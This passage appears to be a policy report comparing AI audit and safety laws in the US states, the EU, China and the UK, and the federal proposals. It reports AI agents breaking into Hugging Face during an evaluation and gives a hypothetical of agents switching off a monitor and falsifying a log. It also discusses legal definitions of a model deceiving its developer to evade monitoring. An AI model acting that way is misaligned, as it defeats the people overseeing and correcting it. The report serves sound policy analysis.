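A further review, in May, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review shows that METR would criticize a company whose cooperation it needed. It is not evidence that the models were dangerous, since a poorly supported conclusion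 can still be true.

METR has also tried to compare several developers. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary, METR saw no long-term power-seeking goals in models in use or in training at any participating company. METR also acknowledged predictable gaps in monitoring, which makes this finding less reassuring.

Reviews of this kind remain optional. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that a trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not. He also complains that the report covers events only up to July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

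### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would limit each finding to a particular version of a system, used for a particular purpose in a particular setting, and require a new assessment for an updated version. Their proposal covers independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems.

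Brundage and colleagues would check each part of the company as often as it tends to change, because developers update their products too often to repeat the whole audit each time. At Tarn, the auditor might interview staff and review security every January. The launch of Tarn-4 in May would trigger a separate check that Tarn had tested the version it released. Automatic monitoring would run all year, and if it detected in June that someone had loosened a filter, the auditor would decide whether the January conclusions still held. Until the auditor decided, Tarn's certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower grade.

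For this to work, the certificate has to list the conditions it depends on. Anthropic's sabotage reports similarly named the conditions under which their conclusions would extend to later models. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale. A developer that was doing so might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more chances to cause harm. An auditor who watched only Anthropic's internal use would not notice when that condition failed.

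There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to invalidate an audit finding. Auditors would soon stop paying attention if every edit to a model's instructions triggered a review, but they would miss changes such as a loosened filter if only new models did. Brundage and colleagues consider this problem harder than in financial auditing, where accountants have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter.

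Auditors who worked inside the company could judge which changes needed a closer look. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear plants and the largest banks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, though Kalkar and colleagues report early tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

### Catastrophic and everyday harm

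Kalkar and colleagues have a more basic objection to the audits that legislators and developers are now designing. These audits focus on the companies that build frontier models and on catastrophic risks, but ordinary organizations use the same models to make decisions about people. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organization used AI in at least one business function. A company that screens job applicants with a model needs to know whether the model rejects good candidates unfairly, which an audit of its ability to help with a bioweapon doesn't measure.

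Kalkar and colleagues worry partly about which skills the new profession will develop. If developers and catastrophic risks shape the first audits, auditors may become very good at answering developers' questions but have little to offer a hospital or a welfare office. They also argue that the need for an outside check depends on how an organization uses a model, so the same model might need one for screening applicants but not for drafting emails.

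Brundage and colleagues, writing months before this paper, give reasons for starting with developers. Every product built on a model inherits its faults, so fixing one fault in the model can help thousands of users. They also argue that nobody can fully trust an audit of such a product unless the underlying model has been audited. They see audits of developers as one layer among several, and want separate checks on particular uses.

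Brundage and colleagues' list of risks, which includes encouragement of self-harm, is broader than the one in the California and New York laws, so Kalkar and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to those laws than to this proposal. Brundage and colleagues checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did no very serious harm. Part of the objection still applies, because the list leaves out harms that are minor in each case but can add up when millions of people use the same tool.

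Giving developers priority makes sense while auditors are scarce, because customers cannot check how well a developer guards its model weights. An employer that uses hiring software can at least compare the applicants it accepts and rejects, even if few do. Waiting for evidence of harm is also more reasonable when the harm is unfair hiring than when it is a pandemic.

Employers and public agencies still need information that only developers have. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside contractor for data about its automated system and could not give state auditors complete and timely records. They want the law to require developers to share technical information with whoever evaluates a deployed system. Auditors of developers will already have collected some of that information, so such a rule could make the auditors' work useful to people who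 mainly care about how a model treats them.

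## What do the laws in force require?

No law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to have outsiders audit its work on catastrophic risk. METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic agreed. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. Until then, American state laws mostly require companies to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report what goes wrong. The European Union also requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and China requires many companies to file a security assessment before offering a model to the public. The United States has no federal law of this kind, though Congress is considering bills that could also override the state laws.

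### What the three state laws share

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Much of their wording is also the same, because New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's text.

Under each law, a large frontier developer has to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights, uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. In California the company has to update the framework every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes.

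When the company releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them.

None of the three laws specifies a test that a model must undergo. They require a company to assess its models in the way its own framework describes. If Tarn Labs writes that biologists will examine every new model, it breaks the law by skipping the examination. But if it writes that it will consult outsiders where it sees fit, it can release Tarn-4 without consulting any, as long as it discloses this in its transparency report. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, although customers and journalists can compare their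 frameworks.

The laws do cover some models that the public never sees. In California and Illinois, large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This would apply to a model like the internal one behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. But the summary covers only what the company chose to assess. California does not require an outsider to check that the company has complied, and Illinois will do so only from 2028, as part of its yearly audit.

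The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. In California the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation (see also BillTrack50, 2025). In New York and Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill. California's legislators had also dropped an audit requirement planned for 2030.

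### Which incidents companies have to report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official title of SB 315, uses the same definition of a "critical safety incident" as California. It has four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
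- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this definition well. It caused no reported deaths or injuries, so only the fourth category could apply. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion probably would not help OpenAI. Still, the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and did not just find a gap in its controls, and that their behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute both points.

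Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes California's bar for reportable incidents as high and reports that the governor has asked how to extend the rule to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The states differ more on reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California and Illinois also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

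### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act in early July 2026. He argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Law firms' summaries give different start dates for some of the duties, but the act's text settles most of them. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs, to operate a frontier model in Illinois. The duty to report incidents starts on the same day. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

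The transparency report has no separate start date, so it is presumably required from January 2027. But it must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. Companies that already have a framework for California can use that one.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on false statements. Because that section requires the company to follow its own framework, an auditor at Tarn would have to report that forty people could access the weights when Tarn had promised twelve, but would not have to decide whether twelve was a sensible number. The required audit doesn't cover compliance with the rules on reporting incidents to the state, because those are in a different section.

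The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could accept free use of a developer's models, as METR did from OpenAI.

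The company has to give the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and copying, and require her to read sensitive documents on its premises. The act does not expressly give her access to the models themselves. It also does not specify a minimum length or an assurance level for the audit. Instead, it refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which do not yet exist in enough detail for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide how deeply to look.

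The auditor's report has to state whether the company "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the report has to explain them and recommend improvements. It has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It also has to name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

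Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact the report on much the same grounds as California allows. Officials can request access to the report, but the company may redact it on those grounds even then. The state may therefore have little more information than the public when it decides whether the company broke the law.

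Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The maximum penalty for skipping the first audit is $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit at their second level of assurance would cost. Most companies will probably comply, because the damage to their reputation from openly defying the law would be worse than the fine. But the fine alone gives them no reason to buy more than the cheapest audit that satisfies the act.

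A company can also satisfy some of the act's requirements by complying with a federal law that Illinois has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law would have to require comparably strict independent audits, so a law that required only transparency would not qualify.

### California's rules for auditors

California has instead regulated auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill of that name, noted in July that several bills had proposed independent audits but that California had not enacted any such requirement. On September 9, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary credential for auditors, and AB 1405, which requires auditors to register.

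GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California statute, which lets an auditor with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency has to consider the applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but not fees that depend on its conclusions. The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misrepresenting itself or having poor cybersecurity. Under the statute, no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

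CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill offered a much larger reward to companies that volunteered. Certified developers would have received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

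A law-firm note on Mondaq (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear. An audit could presumably hurt a company too. If Tarn's auditor warned about a weak filter and Tarn ignored her, an injured person would want to show the jury her report. The final version is better for injured people, who rarely have the evidence to prove that a certified developer was careless, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer.

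AB 1405 applies to anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit". This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems required for an AI system or model to comply with state law. An auditor who checked whether Tarn followed its framework would probably need to register, but a laboratory that only tested Tarn-4 with questions about viruses probably would not.

According to Mondaq, registered auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Each audit report must state its scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Licensed accountants in good standing can meet some of these requirements through their existing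 professional rules.

The legislature weakened one rule before passing the law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could finish auditing Tarn on Friday and start negotiating for a job there on Monday, so the prospect of employment could still influence her during the audit.

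AB 1405 gives the agency until January 1, 2029, to open the registry and, from that date, bans unregistered people from conducting covered audits. SB 813 gives it until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria for IVOs. Newsom shortened both deadlines nine days after signing the bills. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cite apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols.

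The agency now has to publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives December 1, 2027, as the new date for the registry. Mondaq's note also gives December 1 in its list of deadlines but May 1 elsewhere, so December is more likely. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and Newsom released them on November 18. They propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this is law yet, but the recommendations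 could form the basis of a special legislative session, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

Other states are moving more slowly, with Connecticut choosing a pilot program and Virginia a study.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, regardless of what they have committed to in their own frameworks. This requirement applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the EU because of a model's reach or capabilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, though its developer can contest this.

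Under Article 55 of the act, the developer has to evaluate the model with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

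The act does not require an outside evaluator. The commitment to use one comes from the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the act, while other companies have to show compliance by other means.

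Signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question and adequate information security. The Code allows two exemptions:

- The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer has to foresee no materially different risks, know of no relevant difference that would increase the danger, and find that the new model scores no higher on suitable quick tests.
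- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It then has to take the added uncertainty into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exemption makes sense for a smaller, weaker version of a tested model. But the developer makes the comparison itself, using tests that may miss a new kind of behavior. The second exemption could become common if there are too few evaluators, and offering poor terms might make it easier for a developer to qualify.

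Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it, with the results of internal and external evaluations. The public gets at most a summary. The Code sets shorter reporting deadlines than California does for some incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. Signatories must report such a breach even if no one is killed or injured, so the Code's rule fits a break-in by AI agents better than the American definition does.

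Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and evaluate models itself. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer does not need approval to release a model, so an evaluation may well begin after the public has started using it.

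Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarn had revenue of $10 billion, the EU could fine it up to $300 million, a hundred times the maximum in Illinois for a repeated violation. It could also fine Tarn for refusing to let the Commission examine the model.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules depend on how a company offers a model rather than on how much computing it used. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this includes the main public chatbots. Models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public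 are exempt.

A national technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment involves. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy;
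- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability, such as medical advice.

The company samples at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two smaller banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains harmless questions. The company samples at least 300 questions from each, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The harmless questions include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

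The company can run the assessment itself or hire a third party. It submits the results through the regulator's local office, and officials can test the model before they accept the filing. China's system has a pass mark and a check before release, neither of which the American states or the EU requires. But the question banks mainly measure what a model is willing to write. A model could pass with a perfect score and still be able to break into a company's network, because the 31 risks do not include that ability.

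The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. UK AISI tests them by agreement with developers, who face no penalty for declining. It has still published more detailed test results than any state with such a statute, because the largest developers have so far chosen to cooperate.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Test before release | Outside check | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
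|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Only as the company's framework provides | None required | Public sees summaries; the state receives summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | None required | Public sees summaries; the state receives incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
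| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California; framework required from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Public and state see a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation required by law | External evaluators for signatories, with exemptions; the Commission can evaluate | AI Office; public sees at most a summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
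| China, Interim Measures | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilize people | Security assessment with pass marks | Regulator reviews the filing | Regulator; public sees a list of filed services | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| United Kingdom | No statute | Voluntary | UK AISI, by agreement | Developer and UK AISI, which publishes some results | None |

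California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are not in the table because they regulate auditors and do not require developers to undergo testing.

### One developer from 2027 to 2029

Suppose Tarn has revenue of $10 billion, sells its models in the United States and Europe, and has signed the EU's Code. On January 1, 2027, it already has a framework for California, which it can adapt for New York. It files its disclosure statement in Illinois, where the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

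In March, Tarn releases Tarn-4. It can publish a single system card with all the information the three states require about the model. Illinois, for example, accepts a transparency report that is part of a larger document. Tarn sends the AI Office a longer, confidential report. It has hired external evaluators for the biological risks but found nobody suitable for one of the other risks, so it documents its search and explains how it took the lack of external evaluation into account.

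In June, Tarn's staff discover that agents running on an unreleased model have switched off a monitor and falsified the log. Nobody is hurt. Tarn has to decide quickly whether this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". If it does, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of Tarn having good reason to believe so, while California allows 15 days. If Tarn decides it does not, it reports nothing under the fourth category, and the states may never learn of the event. An auditor who later read the logs might disagree, but no American law requires Tarn to have an auditor in 2027.

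California will publish its criteria for IVOs in May and open its registry of auditors in December if the agency meets the governor's deadlines. Tarn could hire an IVO, hoping to improve its position in a future lawsuit, or wait to see how courts treat such audits.

The Illinois audit duty begins on January 1, 2028. Tarn has to retain an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. Suppose the auditor delivers a report on October 2 showing that forty people can access the weights. Tarn would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy by November 1. The attorney general could then sue Tarn for failing to follow its framework.

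Tarn can fix the problem by revoking twenty-eight people's access. It can also change the framework to allow forty people, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change would not excuse the earlier violation, but the next auditor would judge Tarn against the weaker commitment and, under Illinois law, would be right to find that it had complied, even though its weights were no safer than before.

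In 2029 Tarn needs its second audit. The Illinois act does not require it to change auditors. But if the auditor also checks Tarn's compliance with California law, she must now register in California and cannot assign a former Tarn employee who ran weight security until last summer. Firms that can do this work may be scarce by then. By January 1 the Illinois agency must also publish its first yearly report, an anonymized, combined account of the incidents companies have disclosed. If Tarn decided in 2027 that its falsified log did not qualify as a reportable incident, the report will not include it.

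## Should a model have to pass a test before release?

No American law requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, and the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would not either. The proposals differ mainly in what a developer must do after a bad result. It might have to publish the result, tell a regulator, fix the problem, withhold the model, or stop training or using it. Each of these steps burdens the developer more than the one before, so a government should want stronger evidence before imposing it.

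### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. The draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have licensed auditors check every six months that they were following their own safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, followed on July 23.

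It has three tiers. Anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also retain an IVO that is licensed by the Commerce Department and reports at least every six months.

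The yearly auditor would check whether Tarn Labs had kept its promise to let only twelve employees access the weights, while the IVO would judge whether that promise and the rest of Tarn's framework were good enough. None of the state laws requires anyone outside the company to judge whether its framework is good enough. But the IVO would cover only developers that meet both financial conditions, so one that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned $4 billion over three years would be exempt, however capable its model.

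Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and ban the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer takes part.

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of frontier models before release. On September 29 he and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or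 single test method and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Outside check | Strongest consequence | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Licensed auditor every six months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
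| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers, by computing, revenue and spending | Yearly audit; IVO report every six months for the largest | Order to stop release, training or internal use | In the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy testing | No release without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day | Not enacted |
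| White House Accord | Six signatories | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

### Publication and notice to a regulator

Publication needs the least evidence, because a developer can publish an uncertain finding and explain the uncertainty. A false alarm may embarrass the company and drive away some customers, but the model stays available and a correction can repair much of the damage. But publication alone does not stop a real danger. OpenAI published UK AISI's unfavorable finding about GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. The accord is even weaker, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

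Reporting to a regulator takes little more work, and it gives someone with legal powers a chance to use them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not get a bad finding softened first. Developers would also have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to support a "reasonable belief" that it had happened. That low bar is suitable because a false alarm mainly wastes staff time, while the regulator cannot use any of its stronger powers against a danger that nobody reports. However, officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one.

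Under the bill, any loss of control of a frontier model is a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, but OpenAI could have argued that it did not meet California's definition.

### An order to fix the problem

A regulator that orders a fix should be able to identify a particular gap and explain why the fix would close it, but it does not need to prove that a catastrophe is likely. A mistaken order would waste a few weeks of Tarn's engineers' time and perhaps annoy biology teachers with a stricter filter, while failing to order a necessary fix would leave a known weakness open.

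The FRONTIER Act comes close to granting such a power. The IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the response. The bill sets fines for developers that fail to reply, but no specific fine for those that reply that they will do nothing. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrections are mandatory and set stricter minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill leaves both largely to her discretion. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

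It is also hard to say what counts as a gap. The IVO has to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. Suppose Tarn-5 would bring $40 billion a year in benefits but might contribute to a pandemic costing $10 trillion. Tarn meets the standard if the yearly chance of that is 1 in 1,000 (an expected loss of $10 billion) but fails if it is 1 in 100 (an expected loss of $100 billion), and no existing test can distinguish between those probabilities.

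Even with perfect estimates, the standard would allow a very useful model to carry more risk of mass death than a less useful one, although the people who died might never have used either. Tarn could also leave out a cheap filter that would halve a model's risk, if the model's benefits exceeded its risk without the filter. A rule requiring every safeguard that is worth its cost would require the filter.

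### A block on release

A government can block a release in two ways. It can require the developer to get permission first, or it can let the developer release the model unless officials object. If officials are unsure about a model, the first rule keeps it off the market and the second allows its release. Most of the argument over mandatory testing is about whether the developer or the government should have to prove its case when the evidence is inconclusive.

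Some members of Congress are moving toward requiring government approval before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to set up a framework for testing models before deployment. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require testing but not a passing result. Tarn would have to submit Tarn-5 for testing and take part before releasing it, but could legally release the model even after a terrible report. The bill would also have the Energy Department send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might add an approval step.

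The FRONTIER Act takes the other approach and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft legislation uses the same trigger.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if there were no time. The order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and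 a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". Because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk, the power could be read to cover any such risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away. Fathom evidently reads it more narrowly, and a court might too. Congress should clarify the definition, because the narrow reading would make officials wait until an attack was close, while the broad one would let them stop almost any model with dangerous capabilities and imperfect safeguards.

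The more damage a model could do relative to the cost of wrongly blocking it, the less sure officials need to be that it is dangerous. Let C be the cost of blocking a safe model, L the loss from failing to block a dangerous one, and p the probability that this one is dangerous. Blocking is worthwhile when p is greater than C / (C + L). If Tarn earned $5 billion a year from a model, a mistaken 45-day order would cost it about $600 million in revenue. Officials would then need to be about 38% sure that the model was dangerous to justify blocking it to prevent $1 billion in damage, the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic. To prevent $100 billion in damage, they would need to be only 0.6% sure.

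These figures leave out what customers lose when a useful model becomes unavailable, and they also depend on the block preventing the harm. If a competitor releases a similar model the next week, L may be close to zero. Still, for the worst dangers, requiring near-certainty would be far too strict.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a law, an administration can use powers that Congress created for other purposes. Lau and colleagues describe a standoff over export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended when the Trump administration lifted the controls. Under the bill, a company facing an emergency order would at least know the deadlines, the grounds and where to appeal.

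### A block on training or internal use

The incidents of July 2026 are the best argument for checking models earlier than release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and most of the activity came from a model the company never meant to release. Anthropic's models also reached real organizations during tests. A test at release would have come too late in every case. It would also come too late if someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, or if the developer had already used the model to design its successor.

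After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language on containment, the controls that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment language responds to the incidents more directly than an earlier capability test would. A law that only required more capability tests would create more chances for a model to escape, so someone has to check the test environment before the test begins.

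Earlier checks have their own problems. A model's abilities change throughout training, and developers usually add much of the safety training near the end, so a half-trained model may fail a behavior test that the finished one would pass. Pausing training for a test is also expensive. If Tarn's 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for a 20-business-day evaluation would cost about $134 million. Tarn could avoid most of that cost by giving the chips other work, or by letting evaluators test a saved copy while training continued. But if training continued, the model might already have become dangerous by the time the result arrived.

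In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should make a safety case before a training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Tarn might argue that its half-trained model cannot yet write working attacks, that its agents have no route to the internet, and that a monitor would catch them if they found one. A safety case suits an unfinished model better than a pass mark does, because good containment can make up for bad behavior. Its value depends on who judges it. OpenAI's leaders did not understand the warning signs before the July break-in, and without an outside reviewer they might have accepted a mistaken safety case too.

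The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop training or internal use as well as release, and the IVO's assessment must cover internal use. But the bill does not require an assessment before training or internal use begins. If an IVO reported in January and July, and Tarn started using a model internally in February, the IVO might not examine that model until months later. The IVO could report more often, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, but someone would have to know that the model existed.

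An early check is probably most useful when a developer first gives a new model tools or network access, or first runs many copies of it. At that point the model is capable enough to test and is about to gain the means to do harm. Stopping training should require more evidence, because a model poses little immediate danger if nobody can steal it and it cannot act outside its training environment.

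### The case against mandatory approval

The newsletter Amuse on X warns that a required test could delay releases. It describes a hypothetical system in which only three firms may inspect models, each appointment takes nine months, and a rejected developer never learns why. The shortage of inspectors would then work like a ban. Delay can also harm safety, because defenders would have to wait for models that help them find and repair weaknesses in software.

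Legislators could set a deadline and require written reasons, as the FRONTIER Act does for its emergency orders. They would also have to decide what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Allowing the developer to release the model anyway would give it an incentive to supply information slowly, while making it wait would let an underfunded agency hold up a safe model without finding anything wrong with it.

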